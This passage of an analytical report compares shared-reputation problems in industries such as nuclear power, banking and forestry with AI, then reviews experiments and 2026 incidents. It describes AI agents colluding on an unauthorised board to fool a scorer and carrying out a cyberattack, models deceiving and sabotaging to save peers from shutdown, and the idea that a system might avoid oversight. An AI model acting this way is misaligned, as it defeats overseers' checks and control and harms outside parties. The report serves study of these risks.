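European chlorine producers found it even harder to escape one another's reputations. Fauchart and Cowan used them as the case study for their idea of a "weak link" reputation. Critics had called the industry unsafe, and environmental campaigners wanted to end much of chlorine chemistry. Many European plants also made chlorine with mercury, some of which escaped. A producer that had replaced its mercury equipment still sold the product that campaigners opposed.

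If the worst producer determines an industry's reputation, a leading company gains more by lending that producer engineers than by making its own clean plant cleaner. Expelling the worst producer from the trade association would not help as long as the public still counted it as part of the industry.

INPO's work abroad follows the same reasoning. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators. INPO supplies staff to the association's offices in London, Paris and Shanghai. Place told Gallier that a large part of the purpose is to reduce the risk that poor performance anywhere in the world will harm other plants, especially those INPO looks after. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan showed that this risk was real. Camacho notes that the accident halted a nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States and spurred Germany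 to abandon nuclear power.

France kept its reactors after Fukushima, so the worst plant did not decide the fate of every other one. After a chemical accident, investors also marked down companies more if they ran similar plants. An industry whose fate depends on its weakest member is therefore better understood as an extreme case than as the general rule. Chlorine probably fits that case better than most industries, because outsiders objected to the substance itself.

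### How New York's bankers rescued one another

Fifty-two banks, all but one in Manhattan, set up the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 to settle the cheques their customers wrote to one another in one place. This saved clerks a lot of work and brought the bankers together regularly, and they soon found another use for the association.

Depositors could not judge whether a bank was sound, so one bank's failure could start a run on others. A solvent bank could then fail because it had to sell its assets quickly at low prices. The Clearing House first tried pooling its members' cash reserves in a crisis. Careful banks disliked this because they got nothing for contributing, while reckless ones could take more risks knowing they could draw on other banks' reserves.

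Loan certificates worked better. Suppose, to simplify, that a bank holds $120,000 in cash, owes other banks $100,000 at the day's settlement, and has depositors demanding $90,000. If it pays the other banks in cash, it has only $20,000 left and fails. If it can pay them in certificates from the Clearing House, it keeps enough cash for its depositors. Borrowing banks paid the lending banks 6% to 10% interest, which rewarded banks with spare reserves and discouraged others from borrowing unless they had to.

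If a borrowing bank failed, the members shared the loss in proportion to their capital, which gave them a reason to be strict with one another before a crisis. Members had to hold high reserves and report their condition every week. The Clearing House could audit a member's books at any time, for example after a rumour, and it suspended or expelled banks that would not share the burden in a crisis.

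In *The strength of a weak institution*, Yue, Luo and Ingram studied Manhattan bank failures between 1840 and 1980 and concluded that the Clearing House improved its members' chances of survival. Yue and Ingram estimated that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after adjusting for differences between the banks that joined and those that didn't. Before 1907 the Clearing House had issued loan certificates in eight crises without losing a dollar. Banks outside it also failed less often than in earlier years, so they benefited from a calmer market without contributing to it.

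The Clearing House had no modern federal bank regulator behind it, so it is the best evidence that members can police one another without one. But the conditions were unusual. Member banks depended on one another for daily business and might need one another's money in a panic, so expulsion was a real threat, and antitrust law did not yet stop competitors from making it.

### How the Clearing House shut its doors

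*The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013) explains how the large banks that came to dominate the Clearing House undermined it. The Clearing House raised the minimum capital for new members tenfold. Its members held about 90% of the market in 1853 but less than 40% by 1907. It also kept out trust companies, which had begun by managing money for the rich and now competed with banks for deposits and loans.

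The banks had reason to complain, because trust companies could hold much less cash against their deposits. In 1903 the Clearing House required trust companies that cleared cheques through its members to keep reserves of 15%. Most stopped clearing through members instead, and the Clearing House lost what influence it had over them.

In October 1907, a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company started runs on the New York banks and trust companies that had financed the speculators. The New York Clearing House rescued three affected members. On 22 October the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third largest trust company in the city, asked for an urgent loan, and the Clearing House committee refused because Knickerbocker was not a member. It failed, and ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed between 22 and 25 October. Frightened depositors did not distinguish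 between trust companies and banks as the committee had, and the runs spread to national banks as well.

Yue and colleagues tested whether exclusion had hurt the members themselves, using data on the 240 banks and trust companies headquartered in Manhattan between 1853 and 1913. When the share of the market outside the Clearing House rose by 14 percentage points, a typical variation over the period, members' odds of failing in a given year went up about two and a half times. Their main estimates imply that membership gave no protection once about 58% of institutions were outside, a level passed by 1907.

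The study covers only one city, where exclusion grew alongside competition and the number of banks. Yue and colleagues control for the number of banks, the panic itself, and differences in size and capital, but they can't observe what would have happened in Manhattan if the Clearing House had stayed open to everyone. Their data on personal connections support the idea that insiders looked after themselves. When more member banks shared directors, banks overall failed more often, but members at the centre of the network were safer. Belonging to the same social clubs made little difference.

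The panic helped reformers argue for public regulation, and the Federal Reserve took over the Clearing House's role in 1914. The Fed had a similar gap at first, because state banks could choose not to join. Many stayed out, and Yue and colleagues cite this as one of the main reasons for the mass bank failures of the Great Depression.

INPO has the opposite problem, because it wants newcomers to join and some are reluctant. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers, Camacho reports. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. That is reasonable, but an accident at a start-up's reactor would also harm the utilities that pay for INPO, and the start-ups would benefit from the reputation that INPO's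 members had built. In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join as a full member, according to Nuclear News.

### Companies that broke ranks

MacMillan Bloedel, the largest forestry company in British Columbia, left the industry's common front because it was bearing most of the cost. In the 1980s environmentalists and indigenous First Nations began campaigning against clearcutting, the felling of nearly every tree in an area. The companies responded with a million-dollar advertising campaign and a new association, the Forest Alliance, to argue their case, but they did not win over the public. They also funded groups of forest workers, some of whose members blockaded environmentalists and vandalised their camps.

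Campaigners concentrated on MacMillan Bloedel. In 1993 police arrested more than 700 people protesting against its logging at Clayoquot Sound, and foreign customers complained. Other companies, which had less to lose, were free-riding on MacMillan Bloedel. One of its senior managers told Winn and colleagues that the rest of the industry expected his company to fight on everyone's behalf while they got on with their business.

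Two senior managers at MacMillan Bloedel began secret talks with the opponents in the summer of 1994. The company agreed in 1997 to set up a joint forestry venture with First Nations, and Greenpeace offered to help market the wood. In 1998 the company announced that it would phase out clearcutting. The Forest Alliance criticised the move, and MacMillan Bloedel left the alliance, which later folded.

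After leaving, MacMillan Bloedel had less than six months of peace before environmental groups resumed their campaign against it and the rest of the industry. A company can spend heavily to distinguish itself, but it cannot make outsiders keep treating it differently, and campaigners gain bargaining power by treating an industry as a single group. MacMillan Bloedel and five other large companies then negotiated with the environmental groups together. By 2004 they and the other interested parties had agreed on where and how to log, and the government later applied the new approach to every forestry company, so the split led to a stricter common standard.

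Salmon farmers in the same province followed a similar path. They competed fiercely, but in 2003 they jointly hired a public relations firm to improve their image. News reports in January 2004 that farmed salmon might contain toxic chemicals cut sales of the province's fish by almost a quarter over six months. That spring, managers at Stolt Sea Farm, the province's largest producer, began private talks with the industry's critics. The managers were mainly concerned about claims that parasites from the company's farms were killing wild salmon.

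Marine Harvest bought Stolt in 2005 and signed an agreement the next January that gave the critics access to confidential data and let independent researchers onto its farms. A manager at another company complained of "collateral damage", because nobody had consulted the rest of the industry. But the next owner of Marine Harvest endorsed the agreement. This openness also put pressure on rivals that the trade association had never applied, and one of them, Grieg Seafood, adopted the same practices when it received a licence for a new farm.

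Winn and colleagues based these accounts on 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. The chronology is probably reliable, but the reasons for leaving come largely from executives who had left, who naturally make the decision sound brave or unavoidable. The two cases are not fully independent, because the salmon farmers' opponents copied the forestry campaign.

Companies can also leave in groups, by forming a programme with its own label. Yue and colleagues count at least seven certification programmes for coffee, 11 for flowers, more than 30 for forest products and more than 40 for textiles. In forestry, environmental groups helped launch the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and the American industry's trade association soon started its own programme. A strict label helps its members stand out only if shoppers can tell it from a lenient one, and with 30 labels, few people will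 check what each requires.

### When a rival's failure helps

Companies have less reason to restrain a competitor if they expect to gain from its downfall, as other oil companies' shareholders did after the Exxon Valdez spill. Such gains can be temporary, as they were in brewing. Yue and Ingram cite research on American states that banned alcohol, which found that a ban in one state led to more breweries in neighbouring states, presumably because they could supply customers across the border. But once too many nearby states had bans, the number of local breweries fell, because people began to question whether brewing was respectable.

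A competitor's trouble therefore brings in customers as long as outsiders see it as one company's or one state's problem, but it becomes a threat when they start to doubt the whole trade. It is hard to predict which will happen. The bankers who refused to help Knickerbocker may have thought they were letting a competitor fail, but within days they faced runs of their own.

### Comparing the cases

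The clearest difference between the groups that policed themselves and those that split is the power to punish. Bankers could refuse a loan. INPO could give a plant a bad score that mattered to its peers, and the NRC could close the plant. The forestry companies could only disapprove of MacMillan Bloedel. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the Clearing House kept order for decades with more than 50 members, while a few large forestry companies split. Government regulation doesn't explain it either, because the Clearing House had little government supervision and the forestry companies had a lot. But scholars chose these well-known cases because they were interesting, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

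| Case | Number of members | Visibility of conduct | Power to punish | Outside regulator | Ease of being told apart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear utilities (INPO) | 26 utilities around 2010 | High to inspectors, low to the public | Poor scores, pressure from peers, insurance costs | Strong; can close plants | Hard | Lasting policing |
| New York banks (Clearing House) | 52 at first, usually 50–60 | High to members, low to depositors | Refusal of loans, suspension, expulsion | Weak until 1914 | Hard in a panic | Policing, until exclusion weakened it |
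| European chlorine producers | A few dozen | Partial; outsiders focused on the product | Weak | National and European rules | Very hard | Joint effort to repair the industry's name |
| US chemical companies (Responsible Care) | About 130–180 in the 1990s | Low at first; audits from 2005 | Embarrassment; no known expulsions for non-compliance by 2014 | Pollution and workplace safety agencies | Hard for the public, easier for investors | Weak policing and free-riding |
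| British Columbia forestry | A few large companies and many smaller ones | High; protests drew attention to logging | Disapproval only | Provincial government | Possible, but only for months | Split, then a common standard |
| British Columbia salmon farming | A few large companies by 2006 | Low until companies shared data | Disapproval only | Provincial government | Possible for a time | Split, then some imitation |

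## Does the public blame all AI systems for the failure of one?

Bankers and nuclear utilities policed one another because outsiders blamed the whole group for one member's failure. AI companies and AI systems have the same reason to do so only if people judge them together too. In experiments, people think worse of other AI systems after reading about one that misbehaved, and in some experiments they generalise more from one AI system's behaviour than from one person's. But in 2026, the legal and regulatory response to AI incidents fell mainly on companies that had had incidents of their own, rather than spilling over to others.

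### When one algorithm makes mistakes

The largest set of experiments concerns errors in public services. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

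That gap is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. It was about the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, and among 202 people with a background in technology, who read about other errors. In a later study, people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because algorithms seem more alike to them than people do. In one study, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms that calculate benefits at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of human workers who do the same job at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in how far they generalised from the two kinds of failure.

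The researchers then tried to remove the effect by telling some participants that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. Those participants no longer expected a second algorithm to do significantly worse than a second person. The effect also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. Splintering therefore seems possible if outsiders believe that systems differ. But the participants heard this from a neutral source, in emphatic terms, and a company making the same claim about its own product would be less convincing. The claim would also sometimes be untrue, since many AI products run on the same few models.

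The ten main studies show that people expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second person. They do not show how far the first failure lowered people's opinion of AI, because none of them included a group that read about no failure.

### When an AI system acts badly

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include such a comparison, and it studied deliberate misconduct, which is closer to what a misaligned AI might do. Participants in the United States read about an office assistant that was either an AI system or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its colleagues got the blame. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

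Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely its whole group was to do them. In the first study, with 720 people, the group was chatbot assistants or human assistants. In the second, with 684, the assistant was named Ezal, and the group was AIs in general or humans in general. The table shows the average ratings of each group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

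| Group | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One assistant's misconduct made people more suspicious of the whole group, except when the group was humans in general. The difference between chatbot assistants and human assistants was not statistically significant, so the double standard in the paper's title depends on the second study. That study named the assistant, broadened the groups and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs, so it can't show which of these changes mattered. People also have a lifetime's experience of humans in general, so one story about an office assistant is unlikely to change their view of them.

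The double standard applies only to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about an AI system's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They also directed most of their suspicion at the culprit. When Ezal was an AI system, its own rating rose by 2.79 points, and the rating for AIs in general rose by about two-fifths as much.

The stories were invented, and participants gave their ratings right after reading them, so the effect may fade within days. The results exclude about 18% of the people recruited, mostly because they failed attention or comprehension checks.

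Two other experiments had people work with algorithms. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use even unrelated ones, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

In Biswas and colleagues' own experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The system's accuracy differed from task to task, but participants who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Participants also revised their estimates about half as much as the evidence warranted. A developer with one unreliable product could therefore find that customers distrust its other products too, and are slow to change their minds.

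### Trust in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer evidence from outside the laboratory. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers too afraid to ride in one fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, according to Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reports that the share then rose to 73% in an AAA survey of just over 1,000 adults. The question covered self-driving cars of every make, so Uber's accident probably hurt its competitors' standing, though other incidents in the same months may also have contributed.

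The response to a later accident was narrower. In 2023, after another car hit a woman, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. California officials accused Cruise of not showing them all of its video of the accident, which Cruise denied. General Motors suspended the service, and Cruise's co-founders resigned. Other developers kept testing and expanding, and generally dismissed Cruise's troubles as self-inflicted, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023). Quartz reported that about two-thirds of respondents to the AAA's next survey were afraid of self-driving cars, much the same as in the previous one. Either people had learned to tell the companies apart, or most of those inclined to distrust the technology already did.

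### Three events in 2026

A broad response counts as spillover only if it falls on a party that was not at fault and happens because of someone else's failure.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was still the most serious case of unexpected behaviour the company had seen, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in mid-October. The suit names only OpenAI, though Engadget doesn't say how far it concerns the attack.

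Other developers, including Anthropic, disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did. If OpenAI's disclosure led people to look harder at its competitors, that extra scrutiny was a kind of spillover. But the scrutiny uncovered real failures, so companies that suffered for them were being held responsible for their own conduct rather than OpenAI's.

In the second event, OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because of safety concerns. The week before, it had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several American government websites, though it said they had read only public information. OpenAI chose to delay the launch itself, so the delay is weak evidence of whom the public blames. But it does show that a developer can hold back one system without withdrawing everything it sells.

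The third event looks most like a penalty on the whole field. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described it as a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. But the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to an unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. If so, the attack can't have started the inquiry, though it may have sped it up or widened it.

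The inquiry's first formal demands were also narrower than its announced scope. The FTC sent them only to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Both companies had had incidents of their own. Engadget reports that Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites that month, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

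The FTC planned to send demands later to third parties, which CBS News calls "organizations" and Engadget calls AI companies. It will be better evidence of spillover if developers with no known incidents receive demands because of what OpenAI's agents did. An inquiry is also not yet a punishment, and when this one became public the FTC had not said whether it had found any breach of the law.

Opinion polls don't settle this either. CBS News cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The question was about AI as a whole, so it can't show whether people distinguish between developers. A single poll also can't show whether the summer's incidents changed people's views.

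### Companies, product lines and systems

The penalty for an AI incident can fall on the company, the product line, or the AI system. The company is the legal entity that developed the system. The product line is the name under which the company sells successive models. The AI system is a particular trained model, which may run as many copies at once.

Courts and regulators punish companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He said he avoided "anthropomorphizing" AI tools and that nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Under that approach, a company could pay a large fine while the model that caused the harm stayed in use unchanged. Conversely, a company may benefit from withdrawing a model if this reassures its customers. The table gives likely effects of four responses.

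| Response | Company | Product line | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | Pays | May continue unchanged | May continue unchanged |
| A postponed launch | Loses sales for a time | Continues with other models | Stays out of use and may undergo retraining |
| Customers avoid AI in general | Loses sales even if blameless | Loses users | Gets less use |
| A rule that people must approve AI decisions | Pays for staff but may regain trust | Becomes slower and dearer | Has less freedom to act |

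The last row matters most for misaligned AIs. Longoni and colleagues found that human oversight stopped people from generalising one algorithm's failure to another. Oversight may therefore be a cheap way for a developer to protect its reputation, but a system with aims of its own may want to avoid it. The developer and the system could both face a backlash and want opposite responses to it.

Manoli and colleagues also asked whether AIs in general deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment. Agreement was 3.65 out of 7 among people who had read about the AI assistant's sabotage, compared with 4.28 among those who had read about ordinary work. That difference could matter to an AI system that wanted good treatment, but it would hardly affect its developer's profits.

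As of mid-October, none of the three events had led authorities to shut down or restrict one company's systems because another company's had misbehaved. The experiments suggest that such a backlash is possible, but misaligned AIs looking for a precedent would find little in these events. They would find much better evidence that a system could be restricted because of its own misconduct or its developer's.

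### Can a shared reputation make developers less careful?

A shared reputation might lead an industry's members to protect it, as INPO's history suggests, or to neglect it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that neglect is more likely among frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. He recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks and works for a company that insures AI, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

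Trout thinks the problem affects only some kinds of failure. Consumers can learn fairly easily from reviewers and published tests how often a chatbot makes things up or writes faulty code. Business customers have a harder time, but insurers and developers have begun offering to cover some of their losses. The danger is a rare disaster, which Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island". One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and its competitors would bear most of the damage, so each developer has a reason to cut corners on safety.

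Whether shared blame weakens a developer's motive to prevent disasters depends on how the blame spreads. Suppose one of five developers can spend 1 a year to cut its annual chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. If a disaster costs that developer 100 and the others nothing, the precaution saves it an expected 2 a year, which is more than it spends. If the public instead divides the same loss equally among all five, the precaution saves the developer only 0.4 a year, so the developer no longer has a financial reason to take it.

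But if one disaster costs every developer 100, as an incident did in the example of ten firms, the precaution is still worth 2 to the developer, so the developer would still take it. It would not spend 4 to remove the risk altogether, because that would save it only 3, although it would save the five developers 15 in total. It would make the same choice if its reputation were separate. In this case, sharing a reputation raises the amount of care that would be best for the industry without changing how much care the developer takes.

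The evidence so far fits the second case better than the first. In Manoli and colleagues' experiment, the culprit's rating fell far more than the rating of AIs in general, and in 2026 the lawsuits and formal demands went to companies with incidents of their own. A developer that causes a disaster can therefore expect to bear a large loss itself. However, these incidents were far smaller than the disasters that worry Trout, who concedes that there is no direct evidence about AI because no such disaster has happened. After a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible, most of the remaining loss would fall on others.

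A shared penalty also matters less if governments protect the industry. Trout observes that a bailout and a harsh regulatory backlash are to some extent alternatives. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would "only encourage AI", and a White House meeting with AI executives that month ended in a voluntary safety pledge.

Trout describes another problem, which would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Each developer judges for itself whether its system is safe to release, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release such a system. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Fear of a shared penalty would not solve it, because a developer that believes its system is safe doesn't expect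 a penalty. Developers would have to check one another's judgement before release. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could be a start, but that it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

Trout's nuclear examples show that companies can also protect a shared reputation by hiding problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the maker of its equipment, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. Trout presents this as part of the industry's self-policing, but the settlement kept information from the public that might have made other plants safer. AI developers did the opposite in 2026, at least in public, when several followed OpenAI's disclosure with their own.

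Trout's history also suggests that companies may not act on a shared penalty even when it is written into law. In 1975 Congress required every American nuclear operator to contribute if a major accident at any plant cost more than the first layer of insurance covered. Operators would owe the money only after an accident, and they did not set up INPO until Three Mile Island showed them that one could happen.

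## How do AI agents behave when they share a penalty?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model as separate agents. Researchers have tested groups of agents in games that everyone loses if too few contribute. The one large real case involves about 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another around the time of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In both settings the agents often cooperated, sometimes to their own disadvantage. But they seldom disciplined one another for misconduct, and the prospect of a shared penalty seems to have influenced them little.

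### A game that everyone can lose

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five language models on a game that researchers devised to study climate change. Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, all six lose everything with probability p.

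If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p) units, where p is the risk. The two amounts are equal when p is 50%, so the target is worth reaching only if the risk is higher. At a 90% risk, each player expects to keep only 4 units if nobody contributes.

The game resembles the "weak link" industries that Fauchart and Cowan describe. At a 90% risk, a player gains by paying its share if the other five pay theirs, but not if the others pay nothing. Unlike in a reputation commons, the loss depends on the group's total contribution, not on one member's misconduct. Players also could not punish one another.

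Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, gave nearly twice as much. Four models also contributed when there was no risk and paying could only cost them money. By contrast, groups of people in the original experiment reached the target in half of the games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

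The researchers then tried neutral wording that told each model to care only about its own final payoff. The table shows the average number of units each player gave. Players who maximised their expected winnings would give nothing at a 10% risk and 20 units each at 90%.

| Model | No risk, ordinary instructions | No risk, selfish instructions | 10% risk, selfish instructions | 90% risk, selfish instructions |
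|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to that pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing when there was no risk but contributed a full share at 10%, as an extremely cautious player might. Under the ordinary instructions, these three models' contributions hardly changed, even though the models could mostly identify the choice with the higher average payoff when asked separately. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may have been following a default, such as splitting the target equally. Agents can therefore avoid a shared loss as a group without individually responding to the size of the risk.

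The models' default behavior worked badly when different models played together. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last, so groups of its copies reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached it, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The other players could not respond because the game was over by the time they saw the missing contribution. Some models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about half its usual amount when it played with five copies of Grok.

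In any one game, the player that contributes least ends up with the most on average, because all six players face the same risk. Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if agents copied models that earned more. In a population of six, the least generous model spread. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if chance decided which model spread. In populations of eight or more, Gemini's habit of contributing exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. They also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which agents' instructions evolved to be more selfish when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when groups competed.

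These results come from five models playing one game, with ten runs for each condition. The penalty was a number in a prompt, and nothing carried over from one run to the next.

### What happens when agents can punish

Experiments on punishment mostly use a simpler public goods game. Suppose four players each have 10 units, and the organiser doubles whatever they put into a pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 20. But a player gets back only half a unit for every unit it gives, so each does better by keeping its money. In some versions, players can then pay to take money away from others, which often keeps contributions up when the players are people.

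*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment of this kind with language models. Letting the agents punish each other did not increase cooperation at any model size, and agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment. In human groups, free-riders sometimes take revenge on the people who punished them, but the models showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12.

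A lack of retaliation should make policing easier, because players risk less by punishing others. But it doesn't help if the penalties fall on the most generous members. The punishment figures are somewhat uncertain because the models replied in ordinary text, which a program had to convert into numbers.

Models that reason at length before answering may free-ride more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games with costly punishment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). According to a summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models contributed at rates of 69% to 94%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed at 27% to 63%. The reasoning models explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), o1 also cooperated less than GPT-4o, a model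 without extended reasoning, in a public goods game and two other tests.

Olson would have predicted this of a player that understands the game, so the cooperation of simpler models may not last as models improve. But o1 and o3 are old by the standards of the field, and they had only points to lose. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were much more capable and reasoned at length, yet the investigators noticed no free-riding.

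### Protecting other models from shutdown

A member of a group can also respond to a shared penalty by exposing the culprit. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that AI models may instead protect one another, a behaviour they called "peer-preservation".

The researchers gave a model an ordinary task that would lead to another AI system being shut down. Gizmodo describes two kinds of task. In one, the model had to delete files from a server due for retirement, including the other system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the other, it had to assess another agent's performance. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, gives an example in which a fictional company, "OpenBrain", instructs Gemini 3 Pro to clear a server.

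Fortune (2026) reported that all seven models in the first version of the study tried to save the other system, using methods that included deception, sabotage and data theft. A later version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models and found the same behaviour in all of them. The researchers told the models only that the other system existed and what had happened in past dealings with it, and never told them to protect it. Models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another system was present.

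These tests are only indirect evidence about policing. They measured whether a model would help shut down another system, not whether it would report one that had done serious harm. Only the other system was under threat, so the model being tested had no reason to fear a penalty for that system's conduct. If it had feared one, it might have been more willing to help shut the other system down. The companies were also fictional, and a model may have treated the scenario as role-play.

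The performance assessments are the most relevant to a reputation commons because people need honest assessments to tell good systems from bad ones. If models inflate one another's marks, people may have to treat them all alike, and a backlash is then more likely to fall on systems that did nothing wrong. A model that shields others out of loyalty could therefore increase the risk to the whole group.

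### How agents cooperated on a message board

The Hugging Face attack shows how agents treated one another outside a designed game. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access and free use of its models for the analysis, but did not otherwise pay them.

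In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

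The agents soon made rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to "hold" while it worked, or veto a plan. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not reply, another agent waited, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents were less patient. One gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. METR describes an agent's frustration when someone ignored its hold, but mentions no punishment.

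After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. The successful communities Ostrom studied also depended on knowing who had done what. But the agents used this knowledge to coordinate their work. The rules protected their joint project from interference and did little to protect outsiders from the agents.

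Many agents contributed to the group's cheating to their own detriment. Some ran experiments for the others, even though these could crash their own systems and make them fail their tasks. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers, especially among agents that were about to run out of time. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little chance of passing anyway and that the results would help hundreds of others. This was a form of policing, but it enforced a contribution to cheating. The first agent apparently gave in, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

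METR did not notice agents leaving the general work to others while concentrating on their own tasks. But the agents still considered their own interests. One proposed an experiment that would help everyone, then cancelled its own part minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its task seemed too high.

Many volunteers also gave up little by helping, because they believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One noted that its own prospects were perhaps "near zero". By contrast, in the example of ten firms, a precaution cost a firm more than the firm gained from it. METR also used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping others or the group.

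### Who objected

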